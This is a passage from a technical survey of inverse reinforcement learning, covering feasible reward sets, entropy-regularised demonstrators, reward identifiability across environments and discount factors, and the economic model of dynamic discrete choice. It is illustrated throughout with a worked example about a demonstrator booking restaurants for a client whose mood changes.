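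These results extend to tasks with many steps in a deterministic environment, such as writing a text word by word, because the learner can treat the whole sequence of actions as one answer. When the environment is random, a fixed sequence is no longer a sensible plan. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, let the learner practise in the environment without seeing any rewards. Their algorithm repeatedly looks for a reward function in a class $\mathcal R$ under which the demonstrator outperforms the learner, fits a model of the environment to the practice runs, and plans for that reward. If total rewards are at most 1, it needs on the order of $\sigma_E^2\ln|\mathcal R|/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations for a loss of $\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance of the demonstrator's total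 reward. They also prove a lower bound of order $\sigma_E^2/\varepsilon^2$ for any method. Practice therefore lets the learner use a reward class instead of a policy class, but the number of demonstrations needed still grows with the variance of the demonstrator's total reward.

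## Rewards consistent with an optimal demonstrator

To infer the reward function itself, and not only produce good answers, a learner can start by assuming that the demonstrator is optimal. Each of the demonstrator's choices then rules out every reward function under which another action would have been better.

### The inequalities

A policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when no single change of action would improve it, so that for every state $s$ and action $a$

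$$Q^\pi(s,\pi(s)) \ge Q^\pi(s,a).$$

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* turns this condition into inequalities for the unknown reward. As Cao and colleagues note, it assumes finitely many states and actions, a deterministic policy and a reward $R(s)$ that depends only on the state. Both sides then contain the same immediate reward, which cancels. What remains is a comparison of where the two actions lead:

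$$\sum_{s'}\bigl(\mathcal{T}(s'\mid s,\pi(s))-\mathcal{T}(s'\mid s,a)\bigr)V^\pi(s')\ge 0.$$

Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, goes through this derivation. To express the inequality in terms of $R$, let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy and $P_a$ the matrix when the agent always takes action $a$. Since $V^\pi = R+\gamma P_\pi V^\pi$, the values are $V^\pi=(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$, and the condition becomes

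$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ge 0$$

in every component and for every action $a$. If the learner knows the policy and the transition probabilities, everything here except $R$ is a known number, so the inequalities are linear. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $n(k-1)$ of them. If the reward also depends on the action, the immediate rewards no longer cancel, but the inequalities are still linear.

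The rewards that satisfy all the inequalities form the feasible reward set. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) traces the idea to Ng and Russell and credits a 2021 paper by Metelli and others with defining the set explicitly.

### A client with two moods

Suppose a client is either happy or unhappy each evening, and the demonstrator books him a plain or a starred restaurant. His chance of being happy the next evening depends on his mood and the dinner:

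| Tonight | After a plain dinner | After a starred dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Unhappy | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The demonstrator receives a reward of $u$ on each evening when he is happy, and a starred dinner reduces her reward by $c$. Either number may be negative. The discount factor is 0.8. She books plain restaurants when he is happy and starred ones when he is unhappy, and the learner tries to infer $u$ and $c$.

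Under her policy, the client is happy the next evening with probability 0.7 whatever his mood tonight. A happy evening is therefore worth more than an unhappy one only through the immediate reward, and the difference is $u+c$. A starred dinner raises the chance of a happy client by 0.25 if he is happy already and by 0.5 if he is not. After discounting, these gains are worth $0.2(u+c)$ and $0.4(u+c)$. Her policy is optimal if the cost of a star is at least the first amount and at most the second:

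$$0.2(u+c)\le c\le 0.4(u+c), \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{u}{4}\le c\le\frac{2u}{3}.$$

With $u$ on the horizontal axis and $c$ on the vertical axis, the feasible set is a wedge with its tip at the origin and edges of slope 1/4 and 2/3. The feasible sets for the other three policies, calculated the same way, fill the rest of the plane. The last column gives each set's share of the square in which $u$ and $c$ lie between −1 and 1.

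| Happy | Unhappy | Feasible if $u\ge0$ | Feasible if $u<0$ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain | starred | $u/4\le c\le 2u/3$ | none | 5% |
| starred | starred | $c\le u/4$ | $c\le u/2$ | 47% |
| plain | plain | $c\ge 2u/3$ | $c\ge u/3$ | 46% |
| starred | plain | only $u=c=0$ | $u/2\le c\le u/3$ | 2% |

The learner can also eliminate rewards one booking at a time. When the demonstrator first books a plain dinner for the happy client, the learner removes every reward under which a starred dinner would have been strictly better, which means those with $c<u/4$ if $u\ge0$, or $c<u/3$ if $u<0$. When she first books a starred dinner for the unhappy client, the learner removes the rewards with $c>2u/3$ if $u\ge0$, or $c>u/2$ if $u<0$. Only the wedge remains, and no later booking by the same policy makes it smaller.

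The result depends on which rewards the learner considers. If the learner assumed, as Ng and Russell do, that the reward depends only on the state, $c$ would have to be zero. The only solution to the inequalities would then be $u=0$, although the demonstrator is optimal and cares whether the client is happy.

### Why more than one reward always remains

A constant reward makes every policy equally good, so it satisfies all the inequalities whatever the demonstrator does. In the example, this reward is the point $u=c=0$. Multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies both sides of every inequality, so if the true values are $u=2$ and $c=1$, then $u=200$ and $c=100$ fit just as well. Adding a constant to every reward also preserves the inequalities.

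Rescaling the reward doesn't affect what the demonstrator would do for other clients, but the ratio of $c$ to $u$ does. Suppose another client differs only in that a plain dinner cheers him up with probability 0.4 instead of 0.2 when he is unhappy. The ratios 0.3 and 0.5 both lie in the original wedge, but when this client is unhappy, a demonstrator with $c=0.3u$ would still book him a starred restaurant, while one with $c=0.5u$ would book a plain one.

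Ng and Russell use linear programming to choose the reward in the set that maximizes the sum, over states, of how much better the observed action is than the next best. Here that sum is $0.2u+0.2c$. If $u$ and $c$ are at most 1, it is largest at $u=1$ and $c=2/3$, on the upper edge of the wedge. Under this reward the two dinners are tied when the client is unhappy, so even a rule designed to separate the observed actions from the alternatives may leave them tied in some states.

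### What mixing reveals

An optimal demonstrator mixes only between equally good actions, so seeing her take two actions in the same state turns an inequality into an equation. Suppose she always books a starred restaurant when the client is unhappy but books both kinds when he is happy. Then $c=u/4$, and the wedge shrinks to its lower edge. The learner now knows the ratio $c/u$, which a deterministic demonstrator would have left uncertain, but not the scale of the rewards.

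How often she books each kind gives no further information. Booking a star on one happy evening in a hundred implies the same tie as booking one on ninety-nine. If she followed a softmax rule instead, the frequencies would depend on the size of the difference in value. Exact ties are also a coincidence, since almost any small change in $u$ or $c$ would break them. A learner that sees both actions in one state therefore has some reason to doubt that the demonstrator is optimal.

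### One mistaken booking

Let the true values be $u=2$ and $c=1$, in the middle of the wedge. The demonstrator ticks the wrong box and books a starred restaurant for the happy client. A learner that assumes she is optimal concludes that the two dinners are tied and keeps only rewards with $c=u/4$. This excludes the true reward and makes the estimated cost of a star, relative to $u$, half its true value. Because the exclusion is permanent, later correct bookings cannot restore the true reward.

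If she also once books a plain restaurant for the unhappy client, the learner adds the equation $c=2u/3$. Both equations hold only if $u=c=0$. Her two slips therefore leave the learner with a reward that is consistent with any behaviour, so it can't be used to predict what she will do.

The learner could treat the more frequent action in each state as her policy and ignore the other actions. This works if slips are rare and every state comes up often, but it discards genuine ties, which are the only choices that determine the ratio exactly.

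### Errors in the transition probabilities

The edges of the wedge also depend on the transition probabilities, including those for dinners the demonstrator never books. Suppose the learner tries plain dinners on the unhappy client and estimates their chance of success as 0.3 when it is really 0.2. The upper edge then falls from $0.67u$ to $0.47u$, which excludes the true ratio of 0.5. Any estimate above 0.283 excludes the true ratio. The learner gets such an estimate 32% of the time with ten trials and about 2% of the time with a hundred.

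A larger error can reverse the conclusion. If the estimate is 0.5, a star appears to help a happy client more than an unhappy one. The only non-constant rewards that fit then have negative $u$ and $c$, so the learner concludes that the demonstrator enjoys booking stars and wants the client unhappy.

This jump occurs because the example has only two unknown numbers. If the reward for each combination of mood and dinner can vary freely, small errors in the probabilities move the set only a little. With the estimate of 0.3, lowering the reward for a plain dinner with an unhappy client by 0.04 makes the true reward feasible again. A sensible requirement is therefore that every reward in the true set be close to one in the estimated set, and vice versa.

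Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, determine how many samples this takes. For $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps, accuracy $\epsilon$ and confidence $1-\delta$, any method needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\Bigl(\log\frac1\delta+S\Bigr)$$

samples in the worst case. Sampling every state and action equally often achieves this, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, and doubling the length of the episodes takes eight times as many. The guarantee concerns the whole set, so even perfect accuracy leaves the learner with all the rewards in it.

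A learner that has only recordings cannot try the dinners missing from them. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes work on this case that estimates a subset and a superset of the feasible set, and reports that they are the tightest that can be learned. The natural subset contains the rewards that fit under every possibility for the unobserved transitions, and the superset contains those that fit under at least one. In the example, only the constant reward is in the subset. The superset includes rewards with negative $u$ because, for all the learner knows, a plain dinner might be the most reliable way to cheer up an unhappy client.

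### Demonstrators who are known to be imperfect

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) allows each demonstrator $k$ to fall short of optimal by a declared tolerance $\epsilon_k$. The learner keeps the reward functions under which every demonstrator's average discounted reward per step is within her $\epsilon_k$ of the best possible.

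The test needs a fixed scale, because any reward would pass if the learner could make it small enough. Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1 over all states and actions. To put the example's true reward on this scale, we add 1 to each of its four values and divide the results by their total, 6. This gives 1/2 and 1/3 for plain and starred dinners when the client is happy, and 1/6 and 0 when he is unhappy.

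Suppose the demonstrator slips in 1% of her bookings, and the client is happy on the first evening with probability 0.7. On this scale, each slip creates a shortfall of 1/15 if he is happy and 1/30 if he is not, so her average shortfall is about 0.0006. With a declared level of 0.001, the whole wedge, including the true reward, stays in the set.

Adding a worse demonstrator can shrink the set of consistent rewards. Suppose we add one who always books starred restaurants, with a true shortfall of 0.058 and a declared shortfall of 0.06. If stars were very expensive, her shortfall would exceed 0.06, so the upper limit on $c$ drops from $0.67u$ to about $0.51u$, close to the true ratio of 0.5. Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator always shrinks the set if her declared shortfall is below $\alpha/m$, where $\alpha$ is the share of discounted time she spends on state-action pairs that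 nobody has shown before, and $m$ is the number of pairs already shown. If the first demonstrator never slipped, $\alpha/m$ would be about 0.44.

The limit of $0.51u$ applies to rewards whose smallest value is 0. The constant reward always passes, and averaging another reward with it reduces every shortfall. Even a reward with $c=2u/3$ therefore passes when the constant reward has just under a third of the weight in the average.

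Their two recovery theorems bound how far the truly optimal policy can fall short of optimal under any reward left in the set. Both assume that the declared levels do not exclude the rewards the learner is looking for.

- In the first theorem, the bound is small if some weighted average of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their declared levels are low.
- The second theorem needs no demonstrator who is close to optimal. It requires that, for every reward under which the optimal policy falls short by more than $\delta$, some demonstrator's constraint exclude it. This can happen when she is already close to her declared level under a correct reward, and moving towards the wrong reward would help the optimal policy more than it helps her. The shortfall is then at most $\delta$.

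The optimal policy also has no shortfall under a constant reward, so a small shortfall doesn't show that the learner has found the true reward. Kim and colleagues therefore add a rule for choosing one reward. They take a policy known to be much worse than the demonstrators, such as acting uniformly at random, and choose the reward under which the demonstrators outperform it by the most on average.

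Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The optimal policy under the chosen reward fell short by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with 20. The shortfall of a standard method, which fits a probabilistic model of choice to all the data, fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. The method's weakness is that the declared level may be unknown in practice, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest starting with a loose value and tightening it while checking performance. If the value becomes too tight, the set can exclude the true reward, as it did after one mistaken booking.

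### Choosing the centre of the set

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, study what a learner should do in a new environment when many rewards remain feasible. They minimise the average loss over all feasible rewards. Picking an arbitrary feasible reward works well only by luck, and preparing for the worst one can be too cautious and is hard to compute.

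A policy's value is linear in the reward, so its average value over many rewards equals its value under their average. The learner can therefore compute the average reward, or centroid, and plan for it.

The average depends on how the learner weights the rewards. In the two-mood example, giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 puts 47% of the weight on rewards that favour always booking stars and only 5% on those that favour the demonstrator's policy. Lazzati and Metelli prove that such imbalances can occur. They instead limit the sizes of the optimal values and of the advantages, which measure how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average. With suitable limits, every deterministic policy gets the same volume of rewards.

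For an optimal, deterministic demonstrator, the centroid is then 1 for the action she takes in each state she visits and 0 for every other action in that state, up to scale and an added constant. The learner can compute it without knowing the transition probabilities. A policy that is optimal for the centroid is also optimal for the true reward in the original environment.

In a new environment, a learner that uses the centroid as its reward mostly repeats the demonstrator's actions. Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effect of the movement actions in simulations on small grids and found that the learner still tried to replay what the demonstrator had done. But the demonstrator might want different actions in the new environment. In the example, the centroid assigns a reward of 1 to a starred dinner for an unhappy client. The true reward is lowest there, because she pays for the star only to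 make him happy later. If a new client's mood did not depend on his dinner, she would stop booking starred dinners, but the learner would continue.

The centroid is cheap to estimate. With $N$ recordings of $H$ steps each, where $H$ is at least the number of states, the learner finds it exactly with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$N\ge\frac{1}{p}\ln\frac{n}{\delta},$$

where $n$ is the number of states the demonstrator can reach and $p$ is the probability that one recording includes the state she is least likely to visit. If each recording covers two evenings and starts with a happy client, $p$ is 0.3, and 18 recordings are enough for 99% confidence.

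The estimate is as sensitive to mistakes as the feasible set is, because it gives a reward of 1 to every action in the recordings. If even one starred dinner is booked by mistake for the happy client, both dinners get the same estimated reward in that state. A second mistake, with the unhappy client, makes the estimated reward constant.

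## Rewards recovered from a known rule of random choice

Suppose a client's mood never changes, and every evening the demonstrator books him a plain or a starred restaurant. An optimal demonstrator who prefers plain restaurants always books them, whether her preference is slight or strong, so we can infer only which dinner has the higher reward. Now suppose she follows the softmax rule and books plain restaurants on 73% of evenings. Under this rule, the log odds of choosing one action over another equal the difference in their values divided by a constant, the temperature. Here the log odds are $\ln(0.73/0.27) \approx 0.99$, so if the temperature is 1, a plain dinner is worth about 1 more than a starred one. If the difference were 2, she would book plain restaurants on 88% of evenings.

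A learner that knows the rule and its temperature can therefore infer how strong her preferences are from how random her choices are. This is harder when her bookings also affect the client's later moods, because the log odds then combine tonight's reward with the rewards she expects later.

### The entropy-regularised demonstrator

One way to justify the softmax rule is to give the demonstrator a taste for unpredictability. An entropy-regularised demonstrator maximises

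$$V(s) = \max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}\sum_{t} \gamma^t\bigl(f(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\ln\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\bigr),$$

starting from state $s$. The term $-\ln\pi(a \mid s)$ is large for improbable actions, and its average over her choices is the entropy of the policy in that state. The temperature $\lambda$ sets how much entropy is worth to her.

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the action value computed with this $V$. In each state she chooses probabilities $m(a)$ to maximise $\sum_a m(a)\bigl(Q(s,a)-\lambda\ln m(a)\bigr)$. At the maximum, $Q(s,a)-\lambda\ln m(a)$ is the same for every action, which gives

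$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')/\lambda}}, \qquad V(s) = \lambda\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}.$$

Dividing one equation by the other, in effect, gives the identity that everything below relies on:

$$\lambda\ln\pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

If the client whose mood never changes gets a reward of 1 for plain and 0 for starred, always booking plain gives her 1 per evening. Booking plain 73% of the time gives her 0.73 in reward and 0.58 in entropy, a total of 1.31.

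This demonstrator takes every action with positive probability. If she can get from any state to any other, the learner can eventually infer both her policy and the transition probabilities from her record. As the temperature $\lambda$ approaches zero, she becomes an optimal demonstrator. Doubling all the rewards at a fixed temperature makes her choices more decisive, so the learner can infer the scale of the reward from her behaviour, which it could not do with an optimal demonstrator. Adding a constant to every reward still does not change her behaviour.

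### One reward for every value function

Suppose the learner knows her policy, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the temperature exactly. Cao and colleagues prove that her reward can still be almost anything. For any policy $\pi$ that gives every action positive probability, and any function $v$ of the state, exactly one reward makes $\pi$ her policy and $v$ her value function:

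$$f(s,a) = \lambda\ln\pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

No other reward will do, because this is the identity above with $v$ in place of $V$ and the definition of $Q$ written out.

It remains to check that this reward really does produce $v$ and $\pi$. With $v$ as the value function, the action value is $\lambda\ln\pi(a \mid s)+v(s)$. Putting this into the formula for $V$ gives

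$$\lambda\ln\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,e^{v(s)/\lambda} = v(s),$$

since the probabilities sum to 1. So $v$ satisfies the equation for her value function. The equation has only one solution. If two solutions differed by at most $x$ in any state, their discounted expectations would differ by at most $\gamma x$. The formula for $V$ never enlarges a difference, so the solutions themselves would differ by at most $\gamma x$, which forces $x=0$. Her value function is therefore $v$, and the softmax rule then gives $\pi$.

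Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward function has $nk$ unknown values. The policy provides only $n(k-1)$ independent values, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves $n$ unknowns, one for each state, that no amount of data from this environment can determine.

### Two rewards, one policy

This example uses the client with two moods again, with the same transition probabilities and discount factor. The demonstrator receives a reward of $u=2$ on every evening when the client is happy, and a starred dinner reduces her reward by $c=1$. If she is entropy-regularised with temperature 1, solving for her values shows that she books starred restaurants on 40% of happy evenings and 54% of unhappy ones.

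The learner puts these observed frequencies into the formula. The only remaining unknowns are an added constant and $d$, the difference in value between a happy and an unhappy evening. The last two columns show the reward for two choices of $d$, with the constant set so that a plain dinner for an unhappy client earns zero.

| Mood and dinner | Reward, up to a constant | $d=2.885$ | $d=0.385$ |
|---|---|---|---|
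| Happy, plain | $-0.504+0.44d$ | 2 | 0.5 |
| Happy, starred | $-0.927+0.24d$ | 1 | 0 |
| Unhappy, plain | $-0.773-0.16d$ | 0 | 0 |
| Unhappy, starred | $-0.619-0.56d$ | −1 | 0 |

The column for 2.885 gives the true reward. Under the reward for 0.385, she likes plain dinners with a happy client and is indifferent to everything else. She books stars for the unhappy client because doing so loses her no reward and gets her back to the dinners she likes. Both rewards produce the same bookings, so her bookings for this client can never show which reward is hers.

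Her bookings for another client would distinguish the two rewards. Suppose she takes on a stoic whose mood tomorrow is equally likely to be good or bad whatever he eats. Her bookings for him don't affect the future, so the log odds of her choice equal the difference in immediate reward. Under the true reward, she books him a starred restaurant on 27% of evenings, whatever his mood. Under the other reward, she does so on 38% of happy evenings and 50% of unhappy ones.

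### Potential shaping

Two rewards that explain the same policy differ by a potential shaping term, $\Phi(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')$, where $\Phi$ is the difference between their value functions. Shaping adds $\Phi(s)$ to the demonstrator's reward in the current state and subtracts the discounted expected potential of the next state. All her values in state $s$ therefore shift by $\Phi(s)$, and her comparisons between actions stay the same.

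Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that shaping also preserves the policies of ordinary optimal demonstrators. Shaping accounts for all the ambiguity in the reward of an entropy-regularised demonstrator with a known temperature, but an optimal demonstrator's actions are usually consistent with rewards that differ in other ways too.

The 1999 result concerns rewards $F(s,a,s')$ that may depend on the next state as well. In a random environment, the demonstrator has to choose before she knows what the next state will be, so such a reward affects her only through its average,

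$$f(s,a) = \sum_{s'}\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)\,F(s,a,s').$$

Suppose she receives a reward of 0.7 for every starred dinner she books for an unhappy client. Her bookings would be the same if she instead received 1 when the dinner cheered him up, which happens with probability 0.7, and nothing otherwise. The two rewards would lead to different bookings for a client whom starred dinners cheer up only 35% of the time, because the outcome-based reward would then average 0.35 while the other stayed at 0.7.

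The ambiguity is also harder to remove when the reward can depend on the next state. If the shaping term is $\Phi(s)-\gamma\Phi(s')$, where $s'$ is the next state that actually occurs, it cancels whatever the transition probabilities are, so no collection of environments with the same discount factor could separate the shaped reward from the original. The stoic separates the two rewards in the table only because each reward assigns the same fixed values to moods and dinners for every client. The identification results for two environments all make this assumption.

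### A second environment

Suppose the learner sees policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ for the same reward in two environments. The formula must give the same $f$ in both, so for every state and action

$$v_1(s)-\gamma_1\sum_{s'}\mathcal{T}_1(s' \mid s,a)v_1(s') - v_2(s)+\gamma_2\sum_{s'}\mathcal{T}_2(s' \mid s,a)v_2(s') = \lambda\ln\frac{\pi_2(a \mid s)}{\pi_1(a \mid s)}.$$

These are $nk$ linear equations in the $2n$ unknown values, with a known right-hand side. Constant value functions can always cancel each other, so the learner can at best determine the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues show that this is achieved when any two solutions of the equations differ by a constant in at least one of the environments.

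*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this condition into a computable test. Let $T^i_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$ in environment $i$. For each action, the test places $I-\gamma_1T^1_a$ beside $I-\gamma_2T^2_a$, then stacks the results for all actions into one matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank $2n-1$.

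For the original client and the stoic, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}
0.44 & -0.24 & 0.6 & -0.4\\
-0.16 & 0.36 & -0.4 & 0.6\\
0.24 & -0.04 & 0.6 & -0.4\\
-0.56 & 0.76 & -0.4 & 0.6
\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top two rows are for plain dinners, with a happy and then an unhappy client, and the bottom two are for starred dinners. Subtracting the plain rows from the starred ones leaves $(-0.2, 0.2, 0, 0)$ and $(-0.4, 0.4, 0, 0)$. The second is twice the first, so together they add only one to the rank. The two plain rows add two more, so the rank is 3, which equals $2\cdot2-1$, and the reward is identifiable.

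The second environment can look very different from the first and still not help the learner. Consider a stubborn client whose moods tend to last. When happy, he stays happy with probability 0.875 after a plain dinner and 1 after a starred one. When unhappy, he becomes happy with probability 0 after a plain dinner and 0.25 after a starred one. Every probability has changed, but the rank is only 2. A star affects his mood half as much as the original client's, but the difference in value between a happy evening and an unhappy one is twice as large because his moods last longer. These changes cancel, so she still books stars on 40% of happy evenings and 54% of unhappy ones, and the learner gains nothing by watching her with him.

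Rank is also fragile when computed from estimated probabilities. If the learner estimated the stubborn client's chance of cheering up after a starred dinner as 0.26 instead of 0.25, the rank would come out as 3, and the learner would wrongly conclude that the reward is identifiable. Rolland and colleagues give a separate condition for approximate transition matrices. Cao and colleagues note that the equations also need to be well conditioned, so that small errors in the frequencies don't become large errors in the reward.

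### Two discount factors

A learner may be able to recover the reward by watching two demonstrators who share it but have different discount factors. The choices of a demonstrator with a discount factor of zero, for example, would depend only on the differences in immediate reward between actions in the same state. Cao and colleagues tested the idea on a randomly generated problem with ten states, five actions and a temperature of 1. They first fitted rewards to the exact policy for a discount factor of 0.95, from six random starting points. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true reward. When the researchers fitted rewards to this policy and the policy for a discount factor of 0.25 together, all six fits recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

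Rolland and colleagues prove that two discount factors are enough exactly when the stacked differences between the transition matrices for different actions have rank $n-1$. This means that the actions must influence the next state in enough different ways. For the client with two moods, the difference between the transition matrices for plain and starred dinners has rank 1, which is enough for two states. For the stoic, the rank is 0, so no pair of discount factors can show whether she prefers him happy.

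More demonstrators can help when two are not enough. With three environments, the matrix has three blocks of columns and must have rank $3n-1$.

### What no environment reveals

Suppose the state also includes the weather, which changes by its own rules regardless of dinners and moods. Economists call such a variable exogenous. The demonstrator may love sunny evenings, but she can't affect how many she gets, so adding any function of the weather to her reward leaves all her choices unchanged. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward then can't be identified, even up to a constant, from any number of demonstrators. This holds even if the weather behaves differently in each environment. They point out that such variables are common in practice, and their examples include weather, customer demand and stock market fluctuations.

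This is less damaging if the aim is to predict behaviour. As long as the weather stays beyond her control, a learner that misjudges how much she likes sunshine will still predict her bookings correctly. The mistake would matter if she could start flying clients to sunnier places.

In general, a learner needs to know only the parts of the reward that affect choices in the new environment. Every reward in the table predicts the same bookings for the stubborn client, so observing those bookings doesn't help identify the reward, but a learner that has watched only the original client can predict her bookings for him exactly. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which any reward that fits two demonstrators leads to optimal behaviour in a third environment, even if it is not the true reward.

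### Restricting the reward

The learner can also remove the ambiguity by assuming something about the reward. Suppose it knows that a starred dinner reduces the demonstrator's reward by the same amount in both moods. In the table, the reduction is $0.423+0.2d$ when the client is happy and $-0.154+0.4d$ when he is not. The two are equal only at $d=2.885$, which gives $c=1$ and $u=2$, so one client is enough to remove the ambiguity. An optimal demonstrator with a reward of the same form would have shown only that $c$ lies between $u/4$ and $2u/3$.

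Rolland and colleagues extend their test to rewards that are weighted sums of $d_f$ known features. With two environments, they add the features to the matrix as extra columns and raise the required rank to $2n+d_f-1$. If no combination of the features is constant, the rank can be one higher, in which case the learner recovers the reward exactly, with no unknown constant.

A common assumption in machine learning is that the reward depends only on the state. Then a star costs nothing in either mood, which requires $d=-2.115$ by one formula and $d=0.385$ by the other, so no such reward explains her bookings. Cao and colleagues show that the learner can always check this, because a state-only reward exists exactly when the corresponding linear equations have a solution. If one exists, a single environment identifies it up to a constant, provided the actions satisfy the same rank condition that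 makes two discount factors enough. In a deterministic environment, call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them, depending on the action. The rank condition then holds, and the reward is identifiable, if and only if chains of linked pairs connect all the states.

A deadline can make the reward identifiable without demonstrations from a second environment. In *Reward identification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Kuno Kim and others studied entropy-regularised demonstrators in deterministic tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, assuming that the reward stays the same throughout. Cao and colleagues extended the result to random environments and to tasks with a known final reward.

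Suppose the client with two moods leaves town on a known date, and nothing after that matters to the demonstrator. On the last evening her choice has no later effect that she cares about, so she books a star with probability 27% in either mood, and the learner finds that $c=1$. On the evening before, she books one with probability 35% if he is happy and 45% if he is not, so the log odds have risen from −1 to −0.6 and −0.2 respectively. A star raises the chance of a happy last evening by 0.25 if he is happy and 0.5 if he is not, which after discounting is worth $0.2u$ or $0.4u$. Equating either value to the corresponding rise in log odds gives $u=2$. The learner has found the whole reward, up to a constant, from how her behaviour changes as the deadline approaches, without assuming in advance that a star costs the same in both moods.

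For longer tasks, Cao and colleagues require that every state be reachable from the start in the same number of steps, and that different sequences of actions result in sufficiently different amounts of time spent in each state. In one of their examples, state A leads to B or C, C leads to B, and B leads back to A, and seven steps are enough. But the learner needs many demonstrations, because each one shows only one choice for each number of steps left before the deadline.

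### The same model in economics

Economists studied this problem, under the name dynamic discrete choice, for years before machine learning researchers did. They want to know how people would respond to untried policies. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily that its history provides little evidence of how a lower tax would work. Researchers estimated drivers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax and used the estimates to simulate alternatives.

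In the economic model that John Rust published in 1987, which builds on Daniel McFadden's work on single choices, the demonstrator always takes the best action and has no preference for being unpredictable. Each evening, each action $a$ has a bonus $\varepsilon(a)$ that she sees and the observer does not, and she chooses the action with the largest $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$. The demonstrator who hears on the telephone that her client is celebrating has this kind of private information.

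Rust assumed that the bonuses are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, which leads to the softmax rule. With unit scale, $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$ falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{Q(s,a)-x})$, apart from a shift that affects all actions equally. The probability density for action $a$ to total $x$ while all the others fall below $x$ is $e^{Q(s,a)-x}\exp(-Se^{-x})$, where $S=\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}$. Integrating over $x$ gives $e^{Q(s,a)}/S$, the probability that $a$ is chosen.

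*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two models are equivalent if the bonuses average zero and their scale equals the temperature. They then have the same values, policy and distribution over records, so it is impossible to tell them apart from records. But the assumptions are easier to question in the economists' version. It requires the bonuses to be independent from one evening to the next, and a week-long celebration would violate that. The survey also questions the entropy explanation, since it is unclear why people should care how random their own choices are.

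Rust estimated rewards by trying different parameters and solving for the demonstrator's values again for each one. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid most of this solving. The log odds between two actions equal the difference in their values, so an economist can estimate those differences by counting choices, though the resulting reward estimates are somewhat less precise. But counting choices reveals only the differences between the values of actions in the same state. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that the reward is therefore ambiguous, and Kang credits them with proving, long before Cao and colleagues, that state potentials account for essentially all of the ambiguity.

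Their solution is to assume that the reward of one action, the anchor, is known in every state. In Rust's study of bus maintenance, the anchor was replacing the engine, whose price is on record. If the anchor action $b$ earns zero, the identity $\lambda\ln\pi=Q-V$ gives

$$V(s) = -\lambda\ln\pi(b \mid s) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,b)V(s').$$

This linear equation has one solution. Once the learner has $V$, the formula of Cao and colleagues gives the reward of every other action.

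Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, because it rules out no behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls it "far from innocuous". Both are right. The anchor is troubling because it is compatible with every policy, so no record of behaviour can show that it is wrong.

Suppose the learner assumes that a plain dinner earns the demonstrator zero in either mood. The equations then give a starred dinner a reward of −1/3 when the client is happy and +1/3 when he is not. These rewards fit the demonstrations perfectly but give poor predictions for the stoic. If the learner had used the correct values of 2 and 0 for plain dinners, it would have recovered the true reward.

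| Assumption | Happy, plain | Happy, starred | Unhappy, plain | Unhappy, starred | Predicted stars for the stoic (happy, unhappy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 27%, 27% |
| Plain dinners earn zero | 0 | −0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 42%, 58% |
| All states have equal value | −0.50 | −0.93 | −0.77 | −0.62 | 40%, 54% |

The last row comes from machine learning, where many methods assume that the probability of a whole run grows exponentially with the total reward along it. Cao and colleagues observe that in a random environment this amounts to treating the value function as constant, as if the demonstrator never looked ahead. The reward is then $\lambda\ln\pi(a \mid s)$. A learner that applies this reward to the stoic predicts the old frequencies, as it would if it had copied the demonstrator's policy.

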